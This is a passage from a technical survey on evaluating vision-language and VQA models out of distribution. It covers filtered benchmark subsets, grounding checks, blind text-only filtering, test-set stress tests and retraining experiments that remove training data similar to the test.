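GQA-OOD and VQA-CE largely avoid this problem because they select items by answer counts and rules instead of a VQA model's errors. Where a filter does need model predictions, the remedy is to select items with one group of models and test different models on those items. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with image and text classifiers in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. In a stricter check, they took the two groups from different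 architecture families, such as ResNets and Vision Transformers. The pattern they were studying changed in strength, but their conclusions stayed the same.

### Shortcuts that the filter doesn't target

GQA-OOD tests whether a model avoids the common answer when a rare one is correct, but it doesn't control how the model arrives at the rare answer. For example, if all the blue roses in the training set and in GQA-OOD's tail appear in florists' shops, a model that has linked those shops with blue can answer "What color is the rose?" correctly without using the rose. The benchmark would still count this as a success on the tail, because "blue" is a rare answer for that group of questions.

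Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, measured how often this kind of thing happens on four OOD tests. Their measure, called FPVG, runs a model again on parts of its visual input. An answer is well grounded if the model repeats it when it receives only the objects relevant to the question, and changes it when it receives only the other objects. The table gives percentages of all questions, except in the last column, which gives the poorly grounded share of the correct answers:

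| Test data | Model | Correct, well grounded | Correct, poorly grounded | Poorly grounded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-OOD head | UpDn | 20.95 | 42.23 | 67% |
| GQA-OOD tail | UpDn | 15.82 | 27.90 | 64% |
| GQA-OOD head | LXMERT | 21.31 | 44.23 | 67% |
| GQA-OOD tail | LXMERT | 16.06 | 31.03 | 66% |
| VQA-CP v2 test set | UpDn | 14.16 | 36.15 | 72% |
| VQA-CP v2 test set | LXMERT | 11.30 | 39.81 | 78% |

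On the tail, about two-thirds of the correct answers didn't depend on the relevant objects in the way the measure requires. The share is almost as high as on the head, so the filter removed well-grounded and poorly grounded correct answers at nearly the same rate. Retraining on VQA-CP didn't solve the problem either. The measure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because a model may use the relevant object together with its surroundings and change its answer when the surroundings are missing. Even so, high accuracy on these tests is weak evidence that a model uses the right part of the picture.

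As a remedy, Reich and Schultz built GQA-AUG, which changes the relevant object but keeps the question the same. They took about 16,000 open GQA questions whose answer is an object name, such as "cat". They replaced each answer with up to ten others from the same category, such as "dog" or "bird", and edited the visual input to match, which produced about 156,000 new test items. The editing is easy because the models receive a list of objects described by word vectors. A model that takes pixels would need altered photographs.

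| Model | Original questions | Edited questions |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.09% | 16.27% |
| LXMERT | 41.95% | 13.79% |
| UpDn, trained with the relevant objects always present | 41.67% | 64.36% |
| VLR, which applies rules to look up the answer | 39.08% | 81.23% |

All four models score about 40% on the original questions, but their scores on the edited questions differ widely. VLR does better on the edited questions than on the originals, presumably because the edited input always contains the object it has to find. The edited questions are therefore answerable, and UpDn scores 16.27% on them because it fails to use the new object. UpDn gives correct but poorly grounded answers to only 3.7% of the edited questions, compared with 27.9% of GQA-OOD's tail. The edited items are new, so this is no longer a filtered test, but a tester could make the same edits to the inputs of a finished model.

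### How precise is a score on 1,063 questions?

A filter discards data, so scores on the subset are less precise. GQA-OOD's test tail has 1,063 questions. If a model's results on them were independent, the standard error of its accuracy $p$ would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1063}},$$

or about 1.5 points for a score near 50%. A 95% confidence interval would extend three points in each direction.

The results aren't fully independent, because the questions are about only 330 pictures. A model that misreads a picture may miss several questions about it. If every picture had $m$ questions and the results for two questions on the same picture had correlation $\rho$, the standard error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With the actual average of 3.2 questions per picture and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.2 and the standard error is 1.8 points. If the model got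 either all or none of each picture's questions right, the standard error would be 2.8 points. Testers can estimate the actual standard error by repeatedly drawing pictures at random, with all their questions, and measuring how much the score varies.

Comparisons between two models can be more precise than their separate scores suggest. X-GGM, the training method from the previous sections, raised LXMERT's tail accuracy by 2.67 points. Both versions answered the same questions, so only the questions that exactly one version got right affect this difference. If these make up a share $d$ of the tail, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/1063}$. This is 1.2 points for $d = 15\%$ and 1.7 points for $d = 30\%$, compared with 2.2 points if the versions had answered different random questions. The gain is fairly convincing at 1.2 points but not at 1.7. Researchers should publish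 each model's individual answers, because $d$ can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone.

The validation tail is larger, with 17,163 questions on 6,632 pictures. A score on it has a standard error of only 0.4 points, ignoring the fact that some questions share a picture. The tail is suitable for testing a finished model whose developers didn't use those questions for training or for choosing settings.

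### Testing on other datasets

All the items in a filtered subset come from one dataset, however many there are. If that dataset contains the question "What is the man sitting on?" but not "What kind of furniture is the man on?", a score on any subset of it can't show how a model handles the second wording.

One remedy is to test the model on other datasets. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* fine-tuned two pretrained models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, separately on each of four ordinary datasets and tested every version on all four. Besides VQA v2 and GQA, it used Visual Genome (VG), whose questions are about a whole picture or a region of it, and VizWiz, whose questions were spoken by visually impaired people about their own photographs. VizWiz pictures are often blurred or miss their subject, and 28% of the questions are unanswerable.

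These are the accuracies, in percent, for a version of ALBEF that writes its answers freely instead of choosing from a list:

| Fine-tuned on | VQA v2 | GQA | VG | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| VG | 33.4 | 23.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 |
| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 47.1 |

The researchers compared scores within each column, so the test questions were the same. By this measure, a model loses between 5 and 41 points when its fine-tuning data come from another dataset. Fine-tuning on VQA v2 gave the smallest loss on all three other datasets.

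Someone with a finished model would instead read along a row. The model fine-tuned on VQA v2 scores 22 points lower on GQA than on its own dataset, but part of this drop arises because ALBEF scores lower on GQA even after fine-tuning on it:

$$\underbrace{72.1-50.1}_{22.0} = \underbrace{(72.1-64.2)}_{7.9} + \underbrace{(64.2-50.1)}_{14.1}.$$

The same model drops 32.9 points on VG, and 27.5 points of that drop remain after fine-tuning on VG. Testing a finished model on another dataset requires no training, but interpreting the drop requires a second model fine-tuned on that dataset.

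Missing answers explain little of the loss on GQA. On GQA questions whose answers are common in both GQA and VQA v2, ALBEF scored 65.81% after fine-tuning on GQA and 51.72% after fine-tuning on VQA v2, a gap of 14 points. Missing answers are a more serious problem for models that choose from a fixed list. With the VQA v2 list, such a model could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz, even if it always chose the best answer available.

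The researchers also found individual errors that depend on how a question is phrased. Questions with the answer "chair" mostly have the form "What is … sitting on?" in VQA v2, but mostly begin "What kind of furniture is" in GQA. After fine-tuning on VQA v2, ViLBERT got 48% of the "chair" questions right in VQA v2 and 38% in GQA. For the answer "dog", GQA usually asks "What animal" or "What kind of animal", while VG questions often have the form "Who is holding the Frisbee?" After fine-tuning on GQA, ViLBERT's accuracy for "dog" was 47 points lower on VG than on GQA.

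Unlike a filter, a cross-dataset test changes so many things at once that a drop in score doesn't identify which regularity failed. The datasets also differ less in their pictures than in their questions. GQA takes its photographs from VG, and ALBEF's pretraining data included VG and MS COCO, so only VizWiz has clearly different pictures. Both models are small by current standards, and ALBEF was pretrained on at most 14 million images, so newer models may show drops of a different size.

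### Correct answers that count as wrong

VQA benchmarks compare a model's answer with the stored answers as text, so "kite" is marked wrong if the label is "kites". *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* uses human ratings to show how much this matters. Besides the GQA questions, the ratings cover 10,000 questions each from VQA v2 and VG, and 1,440 answerable questions from VizWiz. An answer counted as correct if at least four of the five raters accepted it.

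Accuracy was up to 33.5 points higher when people judged the answers than when they were scored by text matching. The gain was larger for the version of ViLBERT that writes its own answers, and on most datasets it was larger for models fine-tuned on a different dataset. Fine-tuning on a dataset teaches a model how that dataset phrases its answers, for example as "table" or "on table". A model fine-tuned on another dataset may give the right answer in different words. Human judgment narrowed the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy but didn't close it. The judgments are noisy, since the raters split three to two on 32% of the questions.

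Text matching can distort a filtered subset too. Suppose a group has 70 pictures of bicycles, 60 labeled "bike" and 10 labeled "bicycle". GQA-OOD's rule puts "bicycle" in the tail. A model that always answers "bike" is right every time, but scores 100% on the head and 0% on the tail. Merging synonyms before filtering would prevent this.

### How large a drop should we expect?

More accurate models usually do better on rare answers as well, so a high tail score may just mean that a model is good in general. Robustness researchers therefore compare a model's OOD accuracy with the accuracy its in-distribution score predicts. They fit a curve to the scores of ordinary models and measure how far a new model lies above or below it. Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced this difference in 2020 as *effective robustness*:

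$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the fitted curve.

We can try this on the GQA-OOD scores that Kervadec and colleagues published. The head score should serve as in-distribution accuracy, because overall accuracy already includes the tail. A straight line through UpDn, BAN4, MCAN and MMN predicts a tail accuracy of $0.1 + 0.874 \times$ head accuracy. The table compares this prediction with the measured scores for two of the models and several variants:

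| Model | Head | Predicted tail | Actual tail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 50.5 | 49.8 | −0.7 |
| LXMERT + X-GGM | 57.5 | 50.4 | 52.5 | +2.1 |
| UpDn | 49.1 | 43.0 | 42.1 | −0.9 |
| UpDn + X-GGM | 49.9 | 43.7 | 46.0 | +2.3 |
| UpDn + RUBi | 40.8 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 0.0 |
| UpDn + LM | 35.9 | 31.5 | 32.2 | +0.7 |
| Blind model | 34.8 | 30.5 | 24.0 | −6.5 |

LXMERT has the highest tail accuracy of the ordinary models, but it is no higher than its head accuracy predicts. X-GGM moves both models above the fitted line. RUBi and LM leave UpDn close to the line, so their large losses look like a general drop in accuracy rather than one specific to rare answers. The blind model is far below the line. Its head accuracy is within about a point of LM's, but its tail accuracy is eight points lower, a difference that doesn't depend on the fitted line.

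A line fitted to four models is only a rough guide, especially for the last three rows, which lie far outside the range of the data used to fit it. The sampling error on the tail is also as large as several of these differences. A serious application would need many more models.

The relation may not be a straight line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that accuracies on different parts of the data follow a moon-shaped curve when the data contain a spurious correlation, a regularity that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. One method predicts OOD accuracy without labels from how often pairs of models agree. With a spurious correlation, the agreement curve lies above the accuracy curve, so this method would overestimate OOD accuracy.

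Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can even have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this pattern in models trained on colored digits when many of the training labels were wrong. When few were wrong, models that did better in-distribution also did better OOD. The reversal depended on the models fitting the wrong labels, and early stopping prevented it. Teney, Lin and colleagues found such inverse relations in several real datasets.

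### Subsets hidden by an average

On most OOD benchmarks, models that are more accurate in-distribution are also more accurate out of distribution. Researchers often take this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the average can hide large subsets where the relation is reversed. An invented OOD set of 1,000 items shows how:

| In-distribution accuracy | 700 items | Other 300 items | All 1,000 |
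|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 60% | 53% |
| 80% | 65% | 50% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% | 68% |

The average rises from one model to the next, while accuracy on the 300 items falls.

OODSelect searches for such subsets without a description of the shortcut. It needs many models trained on the same data, their in-distribution accuracies, and a record of which OOD items each model got right. For a chosen size $S$, it looks for the $S$ items that minimize the correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on those items. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each item a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. It then measures the correlation again on models not used in the selection.

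In a dataset of wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 OOD pictures but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The pictures left out look like the training data, with bobcats in the center in daylight, while the selected ones show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras. With chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Sometimes the method finds only a small subset. In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognize sketches, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower had 250 of 3,929 images.

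The controls address some of the problems with ordinary filters. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the items that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues think this also rules out label noise, but that is less certain, because more accurate models are more likely to give the true answer to a mislabeled item and be marked wrong. OODSelect searches for this same pattern. Checking the labels of the selected items would help show whether label noise contributes to the reversal.

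A negative correlation across 55,000 X-rays doesn't mean that better models do worse on all of them. If better models were less accurate on 15,000 of the images and equally accurate on the other 40,000, the whole subset would still show a negative correlation.

OODSelect finds subsets but often doesn't reveal what sets them apart. For the X-rays, medical records showed that the selected images differed from the full set in patients' sex, race and some conditions. Most of the other datasets lack such records, and descriptions generated by vision-language models weren't reliable. One description suggested that the selected images in a collection of ordinary photographs were "x-ray or radiographic".

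The search also takes a lot of computation, because it required up to 4,200 trained models per dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues have published the subsets, so others can score an existing model on them without repeating the search. Their datasets cover image and text classification but not VQA. The subsets are also specific to their training data. For vision-language models that had not been trained on those data for the task, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The team warns against reading this as robustness, since the pretraining data are unknown and may have included all of the images or none.

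## How are test sets for current multimodal models filtered?

Designers of current multimodal tests usually filter out questions that a model can answer without the image. This blind filter needs only the test questions and a model to try them on. GQA-OOD and VQA-CE instead rely on answer statistics from a known dataset, but developers rarely publish all of a current model's training data. Blind filtering comes from tests of language understanding, where researchers hid a sentence instead of an image.

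### Hard subsets of language-inference tests

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that the workers' habits often revealed the answer. For example, many workers wrote contradictions by adding a word such as "no" or "nobody". A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer.

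Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, those it got wrong. The best of three ordinary models scored 86.5% on the full test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part.

They also warned against deleting the easy items. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes, which creates a new shortcut. Some easy items also test real inference, since a sentence about a dog implies one about an animal. They suggested balancing such clues across the classes instead.

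### AFLite: filtering in rounds

AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a test of commonsense reasoning, finds predictable items without a description of the shortcut. It represents each item as a list of numbers taken from a pretrained language model, then repeats these steps:

1. Split the data at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the answers in the other.
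2. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
3. Remove the items with the highest scores, then start again with the rest.

AFLite stops removing items when too few score above a threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size. Its classifiers usually take the whole item as input, unlike the hypothesis-only classifier.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI, cutting the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Trained on a random sample of the same size, it scored 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. Filtering in a single pass with one model lowered accuracy only to 72.1%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the removed items were probably just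 easy.

### Panels of text-only models

Large language models (LLMs) made it possible to run a blind filter without training anything. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, which draws on six existing benchmarks. Some questions in those benchmarks, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", contain their own answers. The designers gave 22,401 questions to eight LLMs without the images, and kept the 11,607 that at most two LLMs answered correctly. Experts then picked 1,500 of these by hand. None of the 22 text-only models tested on the final set scored above 26.4%, compared with 24.6% for random guessing.

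*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) filtered MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images. Four text-only LLMs tried each question ten times. The researchers removed every question that at least three of the models answered correctly more than five times, and sampled 1,800 of the rest. They then raised the number of answer options from four to ten and dropped 70 more questions after human review.

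The rules differ in how many questions they discard by luck. If eight models guess independently among four options, the probability that at least three are right is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{8}{k}\,0.25^{k}\,0.75^{8-k}\approx 32\%.$$

MMStar's rule could therefore discard almost a third of the questions that require the image. MMMU-Pro's rule would discard about 5% of them if each model made the same guess all ten times, and almost none if the guesses were independent.

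Filtering also explains only a small part of the drop in scores from MMMU to MMMU-Pro. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation set and 64.7% on the filtered questions with their original options. Its score fell to 54.0% with ten options, and to 49.7% when the question appeared only inside a screenshot or photo. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of those last two scores.

### Newer models and older filters

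A blind filter removes the questions its own models can answer without the images, but stronger models can answer more questions this way. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and at least 60% on every benchmark when averaged over the models. Random guessing scores only about 13% on MMMU-Pro, so guessing can't explain much of the accuracy the models kept there.

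The prompt also affects how well a model answers without the image. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they sent the question without comment. A filter that asks its models to guess may therefore miss questions that a model could answer without the image under normal test conditions.

Recent benchmarks use the same idea with varying care. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images and found they could answer over 70% of its VQA v2 questions, compared with the 44% that Dancette and colleagues' blind model scored. *MemLens* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to reject questions answerable from text alone, but its instructions tell the judge to accept a question if it could only make an educated guess, so questions with a strong language prior can pass. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also removed questions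 that were too easy for models, but it doesn't name those models, so readers can't check for the selection effects described in the previous section.

Repeated attempts help separate lucky guesses from real shortcuts. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried 522 visual tasks three times each without the images or videos. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times. Filtering out every task it passed at least once would remove 13% of the test, mostly because of lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

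Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, propose a score that also takes into account whether the visual input helps. It rises when text-only models answer correctly and confidently, and falls when adding the video makes vision-language models more confident in the correct answer. They compared filters on MM-AU, a set of five-option questions about traffic accident videos, using a model that had no part in the filtering. This table derives blind accuracy from their published figures:

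| Questions removed from MM-AU | Questions left | Blind accuracy | Accuracy with video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,453 | 45.70% | 45.45% | −0.25 |
| Answered by a panel of text-only LLMs | 1,252 | 31.47% | 31.79% | +0.32 |
| Answered by models in blind mode (B-Clean) | 701 | 14.98% | 23.54% | +8.56 |
| High combined score | 836 | 30.38% | 37.80% | +7.42 |

Korkut and colleagues list a difference of −19.91 points for B-Clean, the filter that Asadi and colleagues proposed, and conclude that it removes visually useful questions. But their own definition of the difference, accuracy with video minus blind accuracy, gives +8.56. On their other dataset, the listed −10.65 is exactly the drop in video accuracy from the unfiltered set, so they seem to have subtracted the wrong number. B-Clean still has a clear weakness, because it leaves blind accuracy five points below chance,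 which suggests that it favors questions whose wording misleads models.

### A stress test that learns from the test set

A blind test shows which questions a model can already answer without the images, but not which ones it could learn to answer by training on similar questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat all the frontier models on the held-out test and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

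Most multimodal benchmarks come without a training set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore propose that designers look for learnable patterns in the test set itself before releasing it. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on four parts, using the questions, the answer options and the correct answers.
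3. Score the model on the fifth part. Repeat until each part has served once as the held-out part.

Each question $x$ thus gets a *bias score* $s(x)$ from a model that never trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is. The average over all questions estimates how much of the test a model could answer without vision after learning its patterns. Subtracting the score of the same model before this training (its *zero-shot* score) separates these patterns from what the model already knew:

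| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Score after training on the other parts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

The largest gains are on benchmarks whose designers generated questions from templates. VSI-Bench has questions about videos of indoor scenes, and "2" is the answer to more than half of its counting questions. Some CV-Bench questions are about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

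The stress test can distinguish between benchmarks with similar blind-test scores. Qwen2-7B's zero-shot score was 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to chance. After training, the model gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

MMMU shows the reverse pattern. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the other questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. As evidence, they found that within one model family, versions with larger language models score higher without visual input on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.

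Models could have memorized MMMU questions during pretraining. In the MMStar study, a vision-language model called Sphinx-X-MoE correctly answered 43.6% of MMMU questions without seeing the images, while the language model it was built on answered 25.7%. The study attributes this gap to MMMU questions leaking into the multimodal training data.

The near-zero gain on MMMU also calls for some caution, because it was 5.4 points when measured by accuracy instead of probability. MMMU's validation set has only 847 multiple-choice questions, so the model trained on fewer than 700 at a time, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues note that a stronger diagnostic might find more.

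They also built a faster version of the stress test for template-based benchmarks, using a random forest, which combines many decision trees and shows which clues matter. For VSI-Bench questions about the size of an object, almost all the predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object in the other questions. Dishwashers, for instance, vary so little in size that a model can answer without visual input.

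### Pruning, and the random-removal control

The bias scores can guide *Iterative Bias Pruning*, a procedure modeled on AFLite. It removes a batch of the questions with the highest scores, runs the stress test again on the rest, and repeats. It reruns the test because each removal changes which remaining answers are predictable.

Brown and colleagues released a different set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, which they made with hand-written filters for each question type. One filter targets objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. Together, the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%).

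They evaluated the result with LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Fine-tuning had raised its VSI-Bench score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent improvement didn't require vision. Filtering lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 57.1 to 48.7 with the video and from 44.7 to 32.0 without it, which widened the gap between the two from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

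To show that the choice of questions caused this, they used a *random-removal control*, which removes equally many questions at random. Let $g_i$ be the mark that a model earns on question $i$ with the video minus its mark without it. For a random subset $R$, the expected gap is the same as on the full set of $N$ questions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R} g_i\right]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i.$$

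The gap varies by chance from one random subset to another. Over ten draws, it averaged 12.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the 16.7-point gap with the hand-written filters is about seven standard deviations higher. Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning in video, gave a similar result. Its gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points with the filters, but only to 19.4 after random removal.

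Filtering could also widen the gap by changing the mix of question types, which uniform random removal leaves roughly unchanged. When the automated procedure removed the same share of every question type (again 54% overall), the gap was 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 for random removal, a difference the mix can't explain. When the procedure removed as many questions of each type as the hand-written filters had, the gap was 14.5 or 14.7 points, depending on the random seed.

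The effect is large only for models that had learned the shortcuts. Across seven models, the gap grew most for Cambrian-S and the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, which had the highest blind scores. For four of the other five, it changed by less than one point. When automated pruning ranked all multiple-choice questions in one list and all numerical questions in another, it removed 19.5% of the test without changing LLaVA-Video's gap.

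Pruning MMMU had about the same effect as removing questions at random. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 multiple-choice questions on which the stress test had gained most over zero-shot. The gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, went from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals. One would expect this if MMMU has few learnable patterns, but it is weak evidence, because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

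### What the pruning costs

VSI-Bench-Debiased has 2,362 questions, fewer than half the original number. The accuracy identity from the first section implies that the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B scored about 64.3 on the removed questions with the video and 55.5 without it. The video raised the score on those questions by almost nine points, so the filters discarded useful visual questions along with questions that could be answered through shortcuts.

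The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 2.3% of the easy questions about relative direction but 85.7% of the medium ones. The easy direction questions rose from 4.2% to 9.0% of the test, while only 54 medium ones remain. An accuracy near 50% on 54 questions has a standard error of almost seven percentage points. Brown and colleagues therefore release the set as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench.

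Some shortcuts remain in the debiased set, where fine-tuning still raised LLaVA-Video's blind score by 11.7 points. *SIMS-V* (2025) reports that training on simulated videos raised LLaVA-Video's score on VSI-Bench-Debiased by 7.7 points and takes this as confirmation of genuine visual reasoning. A gain of that size could come from text alone, so supporting the claim also requires a blind score from the same model.

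Pruning can also create new patterns, as Gururangan and colleagues warned. If a filter removes objects of typical size, a model could learn to avoid typical answers. Brown and colleagues didn't run their stress test on the pruned set, and they recommend doing so before releasing any new version.

Which questions are removed depends heavily on the diagnostic. In one comparison, the language model selected 200 questions for removal and the random forest selected 1,000, but only 68 questions were in both sets. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 39. The disagreement may arise partly because the language model version ranked questions by its gain over zero-shot, while the forest version ranked them by $s(x)$ alone. The top 1,000 questions selected with Qwen2-7B and with LLaMA-3-8B overlapped by about 60%.

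Randomly dividing the questions into parts can also inflate the scores, because several questions may be about the same scene. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same part, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

Finally, no text-only test can find a shortcut that uses the image, such as the racket rule from VQA-CE.

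### Removing shortcuts doesn't make a test out of distribution

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to filter the training and test data in the same way, so both still had the same distribution, and then trained new models on the filtered training data. RoBERTa's 30-point drop is therefore an in-distribution result on a harder dataset.

By contrast, Gururangan and colleagues created the hard subset of SNLI by leaving the training data unchanged and selecting test items on which a pattern from those data fails. The subset is therefore OOD for models trained on SNLI in the same sense as VQA-CE is for models trained on VQA v2.

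Whether VSI-Bench-Debiased is out of distribution depends on the model. LLaVA-Video-7B was fine-tuned on questions from the same templates as the test, and typical object sizes are presumably common in those questions. The filters made typical sizes rarer in the test, which creates a shift relative to the fine-tuning data. For a model that never trained on such questions, the filters may create no such shift.

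A blind filter can't rule out that a test question was in the training data of a model pretrained on the web. Suppose an MMMU-Pro question comes from a web page that also shows the diagram and the answer. The text-only models in the filter may fail on it because they need the diagram to recognize the question, so it stays in the test as a question that requires vision. A vision-language model that trained on the page could then answer from memory when it sees the diagram.

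## When is retraining still worth its cost?

Retraining is worth its cost when a developer needs to know whether an ability depends on particular training data. If the developer finds a test question and its answer in a model's training data, memory may have helped the model, but the developer can't tell from this whether the model would have failed without them. To find out, the developer has to train a second model without that data.

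Comparing a single model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar items doesn't settle the question either. CLIP, a vision-language model, learns to match images with captions and can then classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting caption. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied a version trained on web images. This model correctly classified up to 69% of the test sketches that had near copies in the training data, but only 35% of those without similar counterparts. The near copies may have helped, but sketches that appear all over the web may also be easier to recognize.

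### The experiment in four steps

1. Define which training items count as similar to the test. Call this set $C$.
2. Remove $C$ from the training data $D$.
3. Train a new model on the remaining data, using the original recipe.
4. Remove an equally large random set $R$ from the original data instead, train another model, and compare the two on the same test.

In the notation of the first section, the effect of the similar items is

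$$\mathrm{Acc}_Q\big(A(D \setminus R)\big) - \mathrm{Acc}_Q\big(A(D \setminus C)\big).$$

The random set is needed for comparison because training on less data can lower accuracy, whichever items are removed. Suppose a model scores 60% with all the data, 48% without the similar items and 55% without the random ones. Only seven of the 12 points lost by removing the similar items are then due to their similarity. This is the random-removal control from the previous section, applied to training data instead of test questions.

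### Removing the nearest images

ImageNet contains about 1.3 million labeled images, mostly photographs. ImageNet-Sketch tests models on sketches of the same classes, and ImageNet-R on renditions such as paintings. Both are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but LAION-400M, the web dataset used to train the CLIP model above, contains many sketches and paintings.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used another CLIP model to represent each image as a vector, and measured similarity by the angle between vectors. They first removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from a deduplicated version of LAION that had about 200 million. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the images nearest to the test set than when they removed random ones.

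The images nearest to ImageNet-Sketch or to ImageNet's own test images weren't simply the best in the dataset for every task. In several cases, removing them improved accuracy on two sets of digit images, which look nothing like ImageNet.

Such large removals take out far more than near copies, so the main experiment used ImageNet as a yardstick. The team added ImageNet's training images to LAION. For each test image $t$, they then removed every LAION image $x$ for which

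$$s(t,x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z),$$

where $s$ is the similarity. No remaining image was closer to a test image than ImageNet's closest one.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and lowered accuracy from 50.21% to 44.78%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million and lowered accuracy from 72.90% to 69.48%. The team did not report results for removing the same number of images at random. But the model trained without the near sketches lost only 0.3 points on ImageNet's test images, so the smaller dataset probably explains little of its loss on sketches.

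Based on the results of models trained only on ImageNet, a model with this ImageNet accuracy should score about 14% on the sketches. The retrained CLIP still scored 30 points higher. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close similarity explains only a small part of CLIP's performance, and that the scale and diversity of the data help it learn features that generalize.

### Removing a whole style

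A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed renditions altogether. They labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of these labels to sort the rest of the dataset. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of the images kept as natural or as renditions in a validation set were classified correctly. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and excluded well over half of the dataset as ambiguous.

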